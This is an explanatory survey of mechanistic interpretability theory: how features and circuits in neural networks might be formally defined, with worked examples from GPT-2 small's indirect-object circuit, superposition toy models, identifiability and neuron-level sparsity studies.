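# Formal foundations for features and circuits in neural networks

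## What are features and circuits, and what would a formal foundation add?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the numbers inside it, often billions of them, and nobody writes down what those numbers do. Researchers describe what they find in terms of features and circuits. A feature is something the network represents, for instance that a passage is in French. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce some behaviour. Researchers began using both words before anyone had defined them precisely. A formal foundation would supply the definitions, and with them theorems about when only one description fits a network. Parts of such a foundation exist, drawn from statistics, the study of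 causation, and the geometry of learning.

### Inside a transformer

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A language model takes a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A transformer does this by keeping a vector at each token position, the residual stream, to which every layer adds something. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer, leaving out a normalisation step, as

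h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn is the sum of several attention heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of information from them, and adds the result to the residual stream. Heads are therefore the parts that move information between words. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every coordinate, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The neurons are the coordinates just after the nonlinear function. Because every component only adds to the residual stream, the final vector equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the components, so researchers can ask what each one contributed.

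A last matrix turns the final vector into one score per token, called a logit, and a normalising function turns the logits into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, which is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the actual next token across a large body of text.

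A network's activations are the numbers or vectors that its parts produce on a given input. Recording them reveals correlations, but to learn what an activation does, researchers intervene, which means changing it and measuring the output. Ablation replaces the activation with zero or with its average over a reference set of inputs. Patching replaces it with the value that the same component produced on another input. For example, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes running the prompt "the capital of France is" while inserting at one component the activation from "the capital of Italy is". If the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", that component carries information that differs between the two prompts. The test does not detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

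### Features and circuits in practice

Many neurons respond to unrelated things, so a single neuron often can't be treated as a single feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes a neuron that responds both to images of cats and to images of cars. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Researchers therefore look for features among directions, or more complicated shapes, in the space of activations. Barez and colleagues' working definition of a feature is a geometric structure whose activation predicts a concept and causally affects how the concept shows up in the output. The next section compares competing definitions.

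To define circuits, researchers treat the network as a graph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are the flows of information between them. A circuit is a subgraph that is supposed to carry out some behaviour.

The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied sentences that introduce two people and then make one of them the giver, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

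Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. For each head, they patched in the activation from a sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names, let the change travel only along chosen paths, and measured how far the logit difference fell. A few "name-mover" heads in the late layers had large direct effects. They give most of their attention weight to the right name and copy it to the output. Four "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject, here John) feed the name-movers and lower the weight they give to the repeated name. Heads that detect the repetition feed the S-inhibition heads. Together, the heads appear to follow a three-step algorithm: find the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

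The whole circuit has 26 heads. To score it, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the original difference. They left the MLP blocks running in this test. Removing every MLP block after the first layer destroys the behaviour.

### The gap as researchers describe it

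Sharkey and colleagues, whose review gathers the views of 29 researchers, call satisfying formal definitions of a feature "elusive". They leave open whether superposition is true or merely a useful way to talk. They thought the candidate theories had not yet helped much, because work on causality had not produced an agreed set of units to intervene on, and theories of why networks generalise, such as singular learning theory, had not produced objects that interpretability researchers could easily use.

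In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and colleagues observed in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the field still shares no formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Many researchers work instead on the assumption that activations encode the variables of a computation, that layers combine these variables in circuits, and that the circuits add up to algorithms people can understand at some level. Simon and colleagues argue for a mathematical theory of training that would formalise four beliefs interpretability research mostly takes for granted. Linear representability is the belief that features correspond to directions. Locality is the belief that features and circuits sit in particular parts of the network, sparsity that each one matters on only a small fraction of inputs, and compositionality that complex computations arise from simpler modules. They want the theory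 to establish where each belief holds and where it fails, and whether it follows from the training process and the data. Their list of ten open problems includes how to define features formally.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, attribute part of the problem to vocabulary. Researchers use "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" for different quantities in different papers, and often use evidence for one quantity to support a claim about another. An ablation that changes behaviour on the tested prompts establishes the ablation's effect on those prompts, but not that the behaviour has a unique location.

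Features and circuits can help researchers without formal definitions when the results of using them can be measured. Sharkey and colleagues concede that even confused concepts can be useful, and one camp in the field prefers to judge methods by measurable results. For example, if the aim is to make a model refuse more requests, researchers can count refusals to check whether a direction works, without defining it formally. But such measurements give little help with prompts that nobody has tried, or with the claim that a model lacks some capability. Barez and colleagues think these are among the uses for which mechanistic methods are most necessary.

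A formal foundation could specify what a claim about features or circuits means, establish when only one answer fits the evidence, and identify the test that would refute the claim. GPT-2 small provides an example of what goes wrong when each of these is missing.

### What a circuit claim means

The 87% figure depends on the measurement procedure as well as the circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) recomputed it under other reasonable procedures. These varied in whether they ablated whole components or single connections between them, whether they substituted averages or values from another prompt, and whether they treated all token positions alike or ablated only those outside the circuit. Scores ranged from below 0%, where the circuit favours the wrong name, to above 100%, where it outscores the full network. Ablating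 single connections at specific positions, which in their judgement best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, gave a median well over 100%. The order of averaging and dividing also changed the result. They compared seven published studies as well and found that no two used the same procedure.

Different procedures for finding a circuit can give different answers even when the network's algorithm is known exactly. Miller and colleagues examined tiny transformers whose weights were compiled from a known program instead of learned in training. One of them outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". Its connection from the input to the attention head carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation removes that information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. If the connection is instead patched with its value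 from another input, the information stays the same and the connection is excluded.

"The circuit for this task" therefore has no definite meaning until the ablation is named. In GPT-2 small, the circuit must include the components that make the next word a name at all if the ablation sets activations to zero, but it can omit them if the ablation uses averages over three-name sentences. Joshi and colleagues ask authors to state their estimand, a term from statistics for the exact quantity that would answer a question. For a circuit, the estimand would have to include the graph, the prompts, the ablation and the measure of performance. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) extends the criticism by varying seven analytic choices in combination, whereas Miller and colleagues had concentrated on ablation.

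### When only one answer fits

A perfectly clear claim can still have rivals that no amount of the same evidence will rule out. Statisticians study this under the name of identifiability. Suppose a model predicts y = (a + b)x, and the data put y at about five times x. Then a = 2 and b = 3 fit the data. So do a = 1 and b = 4, or a = −10 and b = 15. More data will pin down the sum ever more tightly and will never separate the two numbers, because raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. (Models with such directions are the subject of singular learning theory, which a later section takes up.)

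The pairs with the same sum form an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that researchers cannot distinguish using the available evidence. The sum is identifiable because it is constant within a class and differs between classes, but a alone is not. To determine a, a researcher needs either an assumption, such as that b is zero, or another kind of data, such as an experiment that switches off the b term. An answer based on an assumption is only as reliable as the assumption. Some ambiguity is harmless. Two lists of the same features in different orders are the same answer, and theorists speak of identifiability "up to" such changes.

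Circuits have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network with one input X, either 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B that both copy X, and an output that is 1 if A or B is 1. Setting either node to zero leaves the output equal to X, so the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B both reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly, as does the circuit with both nodes. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates, but intervening on one node at a time rules both out. When X = 1, forcing A to zero in the full network leaves the output at 1, because B is still 1. In the circuit with only A, the same intervention changes the output to 0. Forcing B to zero rules out the circuit with only B in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both nodes.

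GPT-2 small contains something close to this. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called "backup" name movers, took over the copying. A simpler circuit without the backup heads scored about as well as the full one. To separate the two, they required a circuit C to be complete, meaning that for every subset K of its nodes, removing K from C and removing K from the whole model M should leave similar performance. That is, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, where F is the average logit difference. With random choices of K, their circuit did better than the simpler one. But a search for the worst K found discrepancies of up to 3.09 for their circuit, against an original logit difference of 3.56, and similarly large ones for the simpler circuit. Checking every subset is impractical, since 26 heads have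 about 67 million. A later section covers the experimental question of how often quite different circuits pass the same test. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) formally defines this situation, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that merely rewording the prompt template changes the circuit that researchers recover for this task.

### Which result would refute the claim

If GPT-2 small follows the three-step algorithm, it should do worse on sentences in which both names occur twice, because dropping every repeated name leaves nothing to output. Inserting "Mary was happy" between the two halves of the earlier example creates such a sentence. Wang and colleagues tried sentences like this and found that GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% in a control where the extra sentence repeated John instead. They took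 the drop in accuracy as a sign that they had understood the model.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran nearly the same test and drew the opposite lesson. On their sentences the model preferred the right name about 89% of the time, where the algorithm gives no reason to expect better than a guess. They then scored the circuit itself, by the same method of averaging out everything else:

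| Sentences | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Right name occurs twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Right name occurs three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

On sentences that its algorithm should not be able to handle, the circuit does far better than the network it is meant to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation used to score the circuit, which leaves only the second "John" with a path to the heads that detect repetition. In the intact network, the second "Mary" sends a competing signal, so removing its path leads the circuit to the right answer.

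Nainani and colleagues also searched for new circuits on the altered sentences and recovered all the same heads, with 92% and 85% of the connections in common. The list of parts therefore still applied, but the three-step account of what those parts do was at least incomplete. The term "the circuit" had covered both the list and the account. One group could read almost the same behaviour as support for the account, and another as evidence against it, because nobody had worked out beforehand how often the intact model should fail if the account were true. A literal reading predicts failure about half the time, and Wang and colleagues' figure of 23% is well below that but well above zero.

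## How can a feature be defined precisely?

Researchers use "feature" for at least six things: a property of the input, a hidden cause of the data, a direction in activation space, an element of a learned dictionary, a curved set of activations, and a step in the network's algorithm. In easy cases these coincide, but they lead to different answers to questions such as how many features a network has, or whether the days of the week are one feature or seven.

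### Properties and causes of the input

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives the most permissive definition, in which a feature is any function z that assigns a number to every text. The number might indicate whether the text is a question, or how much it is about dogs. This definition does not refer to a network, so whether a network's activations give access to a feature is a separate question. If f(t) is the network's activation on text t, a probe g (a function applied to activations) recovers the feature to within error ε on a set of texts when |g(f(t)) − z(t)| < ε for every text t in the set.

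By this definition a feature exists whether or not any network represents it, so two networks can share a feature and a third can lack it. The definition leaves open which functions deserve the name. If "cat" and "car" are features, then so are "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which look more like mixtures. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper from which the current idea of superposition comes, turned the definition down for this reason. They also considered admitting only properties that people understand, but a network that predicts protein folding might discover a chemical structure nobody has noticed yet. They settled, provisionally, on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They conceded that this is slightly circular, and it is also hard to check, because it refers to a larger network that may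 not exist. (The next section asks how far the neurons of actual networks serve as features.)

Causal representation learning, a branch of statistics and machine learning, defines features more strictly. As Joshi and colleagues explain, it assumes that hidden factors z produced the data x through some process, x = g(z), and only those factors count as features. A reviewer's opinion of the food is a feature in this sense because it helps cause the text of a restaurant review, while the review's length is only a property of the text. The features are therefore fixed before training begins. We don't yet know whether ordinary text has a manageable set of such causes, whether a network represents them, and whether anyone could recover them from data, which a later section discusses.

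### Directions

Most practical work treats a feature as a direction in activation space. Elhage and colleagues called a representation linear if each feature i has a direction Wᵢ and features with strengths x₁, x₂, … together produce the activation x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … Word embeddings inspired this view. These older models assign each word a vector, and the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

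Two years later Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, called this definition confusing. Writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal notes by the AI company's interpretability team, he pointed out that it ran together two claims: that each feature is one-dimensional, and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He kept only the second, which has two parts. If h(A) is what feature A contributes to the activation, then

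h(A and B) = h(A) + h(B)  (composition as addition)

h(A at strength c) = c · h(A)  (intensity as scaling)

The addition and scaling conditions allow a constant offset shared by all features. Olah thought these conditions mattered more than a feature's number of dimensions. Most interpretability methods would adapt easily to features with several dimensions, but if the conditions failed, researchers would have to rethink basics such as how to read a network's weights.

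The definition covers how features combine, but not whether any particular direction means anything. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this. They define a feature as just a subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through zero) and treat whether it is interpretable as a separate empirical question. Barez and colleagues point out that even when researchers can steer a model towards refusal along one direction, the model may also represent refusal in other structures.

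Olah wondered whether to add a third condition, that a linear function can read off a feature's strength. Garg and colleagues have since shown that this is a separate claim. Suppose the activation is a sum of directions aⱼ with strengths zⱼ, and a researcher tries to read feature i by taking the inner product with a vector bᵢ. The reading is

bᵢ · f = Σⱼ zⱼ (bᵢ · aⱼ)

Suppose an activation is the sum of feature directions aⱼ, each multiplied by its strength zⱼ. Its dot product with a vector bᵢ equals zᵢ if bᵢ · aᵢ is 1 and bᵢ · aⱼ is 0 for every other feature j. The directions aⱼ need not be perpendicular. In two dimensions, let "cat" have direction (1, 0) and "happy" have direction (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The vector (1, −1) reads the strength of "cat" exactly, and (0, 1) reads the strength of "happy". A feature can therefore have two directions, aᵢ to write it into the activation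 and bᵢ to read it out. Steering a model requires the first and probing it requires the second, so "the direction of the feature" is ambiguous unless the two agree.

### More features than dimensions

A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network represents more than d features by using directions that overlap, so a reading for one feature also picks up some of the others, which is called interference.

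Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a network small enough to draw. It compresses a list of feature strengths x into fewer dimensions with a matrix W, then tries to rebuild the list as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and b is a learned offset. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. They trained networks with five features and two dimensions. When the features were always on, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, spaced evenly in a pentagon.

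Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31. Non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart and have a cosine of −0.81. If the features are numbered in order around the pentagon and only feature 1 is on, at strength 1, then directions of length 1 give the readings 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a negative offset can remove the two small positive ones. With directions of squared length 1.45 and an offset of −0.45, the output is 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, which matches the input exactly.

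The network makes errors when two features are on at once. If features 1 and 2 are both on, it identifies the right features but outputs a strength of 1.45 for each. The error is much worse if features 1 and 3 are both on, because their directions sum to a vector exactly along direction 2. The network then outputs 0.45 for feature 2, which is off, and zero for features 1 and 3. Even a better decoder could not correct this with certainty, because feature 2 alone, at strength 0.62, produces the same activation.

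Whether the pentagon is worth using depends on how often such collisions happen. If each feature is on half the time, independently of the others, two or more are on together 81% of the time. If each is on a tenth of the time, this falls to 8%. The table gives the expected total squared error in a simplified version of the problem, where features are equally important and either 0 or 1, and the network outputs the average value of any feature it drops.

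| Chance that each feature is on | Two features, perpendicular | Four features, opposite pairs | Five features, pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

As features become rarer, the best arrangement changes from perpendicular directions to opposite pairs and then to the pentagon, in the same order as in the trained networks. Interference is tolerable when activity is sparse because storing an extra feature helps the network every time that feature appears and hurts only when it is active at the same time as another.

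The gain is far larger in spaces with thousands of dimensions. Garg and colleagues consider m features, of which at most k are active at once. If the features' directions all overlap by less than ε/k, then k active features together add less than ε of interference to any reading. Such directions exist in a space with on the order of k² log m dimensions, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Garg and colleagues also proved that linear reading needs nearly this many dimensions, at least on the order of (k²/log k) · log(m/k). A nonlinear decoder needs only about k log(m/k). Doubling the number of simultaneously active features therefore roughly quadruples the dimensions needed for linear reading, but only roughly doubles those needed for a nonlinear decoder.

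These results establish that superposition is possible and sometimes optimal. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over from their toy networks to real ones, and Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are weak evidence for it, since they can also arise when a network has enough neurons for all its features. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. They find interpretable directions, but this is also weak evidence because they can do so without superposition. If the hypothesis is right, interference will also affect the weights that connect features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this a central issue for moving from explaining single outputs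 to explaining a model as a whole.

### Elements of a dictionary

In everyday usage, a feature is often one direction in an SAE's learned dictionary, together with a rule for when that direction is active. Features defined this way are easy to count and label, but they depend on the SAE used, and a larger SAE or a different random seed gives a different list.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, define the dictionary without reference to any SAE. They postulate that activations have the exact form f(t) = Az(t), where A has one column of length 1 per feature, and z(t) has no negative entries and at most k that are above zero. They add a condition that keeps different descriptions apart. For some fixed γ > 0,

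‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2k nonzero entries

The condition uses 2k because the difference between two descriptions with k nonzero entries each can have up to 2k nonzero entries. If two different descriptions gave the same activation, their difference v would satisfy Av = 0, which the condition rules out.

The pentagon meets this condition when k = 1, with γ up to 0.44, but fails when k = 2, since features 1 and 3 together can give the same activation as feature 2. So whether the five directions count as a dictionary depends on how many features are on at once, as well as on their geometry. By definition, each activation has only one description in a given dictionary. Showing that no other dictionary would work as well requires another theorem with further assumptions. A later section examines that theorem along with the experiments on SAEs. Whether the activations of a real language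 model have this form is an empirical question.

### Curved sets of activations

Some concepts have values that vary continuously or repeat in a cycle, and networks often seem to represent these along curves. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, sentences that differed mainly in one such value. They plotted one layer's activations along the directions in which the activations varied most. Days of the week formed a loop, and colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface with hue varying around it. Ages and temperatures also formed smooth shapes, and in every case nearby points had similar meanings.

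Bhalla and colleagues define a model of representation that covers such shapes, which they call an additive mixture of manifolds. A manifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent. Each activation is a sum

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ)

over a few active concepts i, where mᵢ is a point on concept i's manifold and fᵢ places that manifold in activation space. If every manifold is a ray, meaning a half-line from zero, this becomes the usual linear picture. The general definition keeps Olah's composition as addition and drops intensity as scaling. His own version had allowed for curved features, on the condition that every point of the curve could shrink to zero along a ray, so that a ring of weekdays would come in every size. Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that networks satisfy their definition exactly, and describe the word "manifold" as partly a convention and partly a hope.

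They also moved an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" towards the average for "Thursday", which changed the model's output probabilities smoothly. This shows that the region affects the model's behaviour, but two separate features, one fading as the other grows, could produce the same smooth change. Olah had suggested that stronger evidence would be finding "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday.

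In *How to track your tangent space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) devised a test for scaling. The tangent space at an activation consists of the directions in which it can move slightly and still be an activation that the network produces. If strengthening a feature only lengthens its vector, the activation can always move directly away from zero, so it lies in its own tangent space. On a circle centred on zero, the activation can only move at right angles to itself. Projecting an activation onto its tangent space should therefore keep the parts that scale and remove the parts that move around a circle. The test would classify a ring that came in every size as linear, so it does not detect every multidimensional feature.

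Mackey and colleagues first tried this on a small network trained both to add numbers modulo 53, which it did using two circles, and to reproduce a short list of sparse inputs. When they kept only the tangent part, the network reproduced the inputs nearly as well as before, but its addition fell to chance. Keeping only the remainder preserved addition and badly damaged reproduction of the inputs. This was a favourable case, because the network had enough dimensions to keep the two tasks apart and its circles were almost perfect. In three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, most of the content they could interpret was in the tangent part, except in tasks already known to involve curves. They measured that content with a tool that replaces all the later layers with one average linear map, which could miss information that those layers use nonlinearly.

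Linear probes can still be useful when a model's representations form a curved set. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied how language models represent a normal distribution inferred from their input. It trained a linear probe for each of nine values of the mean from 300 to 700, and found that together the probes described the curved set very well. The set counts as linearly represented in the sense that each small stretch has its own linear probe, although no single direction encodes the mean.

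The strong claim that every feature is a direction looks untenable after such results. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false", but accepts that many features are approximately linear over a useful range. How to count features is harder to settle by experiment. A ring of weekdays is one feature if features can be curved. It is two if features are directions, because any point on the ring is u cos θ + v sin θ for two fixed directions u and v. It is seven if each day has its own direction. All three descriptions fit the same activations, so the choice between them depends on what the description is for, or on how the rest of the network uses the ring.

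### Steps in an algorithm

When pressed for a definition, many researchers say that a network implements an algorithm, much as a compiled program does, and that its features are the variables of that algorithm. Features would then matter by definition, because the network computes with them. This definition would also settle whether the days of the week are one variable or seven.

Features are hard to define precisely because there may be no single clean algorithm to find. Imagine a network that chooses the French article for a singular noun. One description of it uses two variables, one for gender and one for whether the noun is definite. An equally accurate description has four cases: "le", "la", "un" and "une". A third lists every phrase the network has processed, along with its article. All three predict the right output on those phrases, and they range from a compact algorithm through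 case analysis to pure memorisation.

Interventions can sometimes separate such descriptions. If the network has a gender variable, the vector that turns "le" into "la" should also turn "un" into "une". If it treats the four words as unrelated cases, this would be a coincidence. But a large network also represents many other properties of each noun, which may disrupt this geometry without making either description clearly wrong. Even a very small network can be hard to describe precisely. For one that performs modular addition, researchers first described the MLP block as multiplying sines and cosines, then guessed that it did so by subtracting approximate squares, and later found that it was approximating an integral. The first account is still a correct description of what the block achieves, and the last describes how the block achieves it.

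The less compact descriptions have their uses. If a network behaves alike within each of four cases, a tester can check four cases instead of thousands of phrases. For facts that a model has simply memorised, such as celebrities' birthdays, a list may be the correct description. Asking for "the" features of a network assumes that one level of description is privileged, and the assumption needs an argument of its own. (The section on causal abstraction returns to what it takes for a network to implement a given algorithm.)

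### Features at a chosen scale

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating no level of description as privileged and stating explicitly which level is chosen. It borrows from renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to relate descriptions of a system at different resolutions. A physicist studying a magnet might replace each block of neighbouring atoms with its average, rewrite the equations for the blocks, and repeat. Some quantities in the equations become more important as the blocks get larger, and physicists call these relevant. Others become less important, and a large-scale theory can leave them out.

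Greenspan and colleagues want the same for networks. Their definition of a feature is deliberately loose: any quantity computed from the inputs, weights, activations or gradients that captures meaningful structure and that researchers can follow from one resolution to the next. The precision is supposed to come from the procedure around it. A researcher supplies a set of features, a notion of scale with a cutoff, and one or more observables (measurable behaviours of the model) with an allowed error. The procedure should return a smaller set of features, ranked by their effect on the observables, and a bound on the effect of everything it has discarded. The bound is what they call separation of scales. If h is an activation and δ a disturbance confined to the discarded features, it requires

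|X(h + δ) − X(h)| ≤ ε

for the observable X and the allowed error ε. A feature can be relevant at one scale and irrelevant at another, or relevant to one behaviour and not the next, so the question of which features a network really has does not arise.

SAEs offer a rough example. As the dictionary grows, a single "scientist" feature may split into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Greenspan and colleagues interpret this as a change of resolution. Peng and colleagues' theory implies that the broad feature lost in such a split should reappear alongside the narrow ones in a large enough dictionary. That would instead favour a fixed set of features.

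So far, Greenspan and colleagues offer a vocabulary, a specification for future methods and a survey of earlier work that fits the proposal. They plan to develop a toy model of renormalisation, similar in purpose to the networks Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition, and a general tool to replace SAEs. They suggest several candidates for a language model's natural scale, such as context length, but don't choose one. They prove no bounds for trained networks, and expect rigorous bounds to hold first in toy models and under restricted conditions.

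They say a scheme could fail if discarding fine detail damages an observable. The researcher may have chosen the wrong notion of scale, cutoff or measure of relevance, or the network may contain what physicists call a dangerously irrelevant quantity, which shrinks at larger scales but still alters large-scale behaviour. In the first three cases, the researcher can try again with different settings. A failed test therefore counts against a particular scheme, and it is not yet clear what result would count against the framework.

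## Are a network's own neurons its features?

The simplest proposal is that a network's features are its neurons. They come with the network, so nobody has to train a dictionary to find them or argue about how many there are. Researchers largely gave up on the idea because most neurons looked polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron had turned out "not to be a natural unit for human understanding". *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) still listed polysemantic neurons as the first obstacle to reading a network's weights. By the end of that year, several groups were arguing that researchers had given up on neurons too soon.

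### What the architecture singles out

There is a mathematical reason to take neurons seriously. An MLP block computes W₂f(W₁x), where f acts on each coordinate of the hidden vector z = W₁x separately. Suppose a researcher rotates the hidden layer with a matrix R and rotates it back afterwards, replacing W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂Rᵀ. Without f the two changes would cancel. With f between them, the block computes

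W₂Rᵀf(RW₁x)

which is in general a different function. Take f to be ReLU and z = (1, −1). ReLU turns z into (1, 0). If the researcher first rotates z by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves alone, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The negative value that ReLU should have removed has survived.

Reordering the neurons doesn't change the network's output, because f acts on every coordinate in the same way. With ReLU, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the output unchanged. Only combinations of these changes, reordering and positive rescaling, are invertible linear maps that commute with ReLU, so the architecture fixes the axes of the hidden layer up to order and scale.

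Many current language models use a gated version of the block, in which a neuron's activation is SiLU(g)·u, where g and u are linear functions of the input and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Flipping the signs of both u and the neuron's outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, so which sign counts as positive is a convention. But a neuron's positive and negative activations push the residual stream in opposite directions, so some of the studies below treat them as separate units.

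The residual stream has no privileged axes. Components read from it and add to it through matrices, so a researcher could rotate the whole stream, adjust those matrices to match, and get the same outputs. (Normalisation doesn't prevent this if it only rescales the vector, because the next matrix can absorb any learned scaling factors.) In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore call the hidden activations of an MLP block a privileged basis, but not the block's output.

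The axes matter to the computation, but it doesn't follow that each one corresponds to a concept. For example, two neurons might both have a resting activation of 2. A cat in the image raises both by 1, while a car raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. The next layer can recover "cat" from their sum and "car" from their difference without interference, even though each neuron responds to both. This isn't superposition, because the two features occupy two dimensions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this arrangement as one of three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The other two are nonlinear representations of features and representations that are compositional but have no features.

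The example also shows that the symmetry argument applies only where the nonlinearity changes the activations. Both neurons stay positive here, so ReLU never changes them, and any rotation small enough to keep them positive would be harmless.

### Rereading the old evidence

Much of the case against treating neurons as features came from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One of its neurons responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one of its circuits seemed to spread a car feature across a set of dog neurons. Nick Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper that made these examples famous. In October 2026 he withdrew both examples in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire.

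Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. Fox faces, flames and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat also excite it, and round things inhibit it, according to 高 (2026) in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, written for the Chinese outlet Leiphone. The supposed dog neurons respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera. If a car feature were stored across them, some later neuron should read out that combination, but Cammarata found none that does.

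He attributes the rest of InceptionV1's apparent disorder to its architecture and to weak tools for studying it. When he and his colleagues first examined the last layer, they could interpret almost none of its neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, he counts 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons as easily interpretable.

Cammarata also tried to force superposition. As 高 describes it, he cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons were still interpretable but more general: one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is a good experiment because superposition is supposed to appear when a layer has too few neurons for its features. However, the toy networks in the previous section put features in superposition only when those features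 were rarely active at the same time. If curves and circles are too common for that, one would expect the network to merge or drop features instead.

### How many neurons does a prediction need?

A description of a network is sparse if it accounts for the network's behaviour with only a few units. Arora and colleagues tested for sparsity using subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Each example pairs two sentence openings, such as "The parents" (next word "are") and "The parent" (next word "is"). The measure m is the difference between the logits of the two verbs.

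To score a neuron, they multiplied the change in its activation between the two sentences by the rate at which m changes with that activation. They computed this rate in a copy of the network whose nonlinear steps they had replaced with linear approximations. They then kept the neurons with the highest scores, set the others to their average activations in the original network, and computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

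where C is the circuit, M the whole model, and ∅ the model with every candidate unit ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also ablated the circuit and kept everything else, in which case the same fraction should be 0. (Wang and colleagues' criterion of completeness, which compares every subset, is much more demanding.)

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures, counting a neuron separately at each token position. The model has about 459,000 neurons. Circuits built from the coordinates of MLP outputs had to be about a hundred times larger than circuits built from neurons, as expected from the symmetry argument. SAE features did about as well as neurons. They had scored somewhat better than neurons under an older scoring method, so part of their reputation may have come from how researchers chose the neurons for the comparison.

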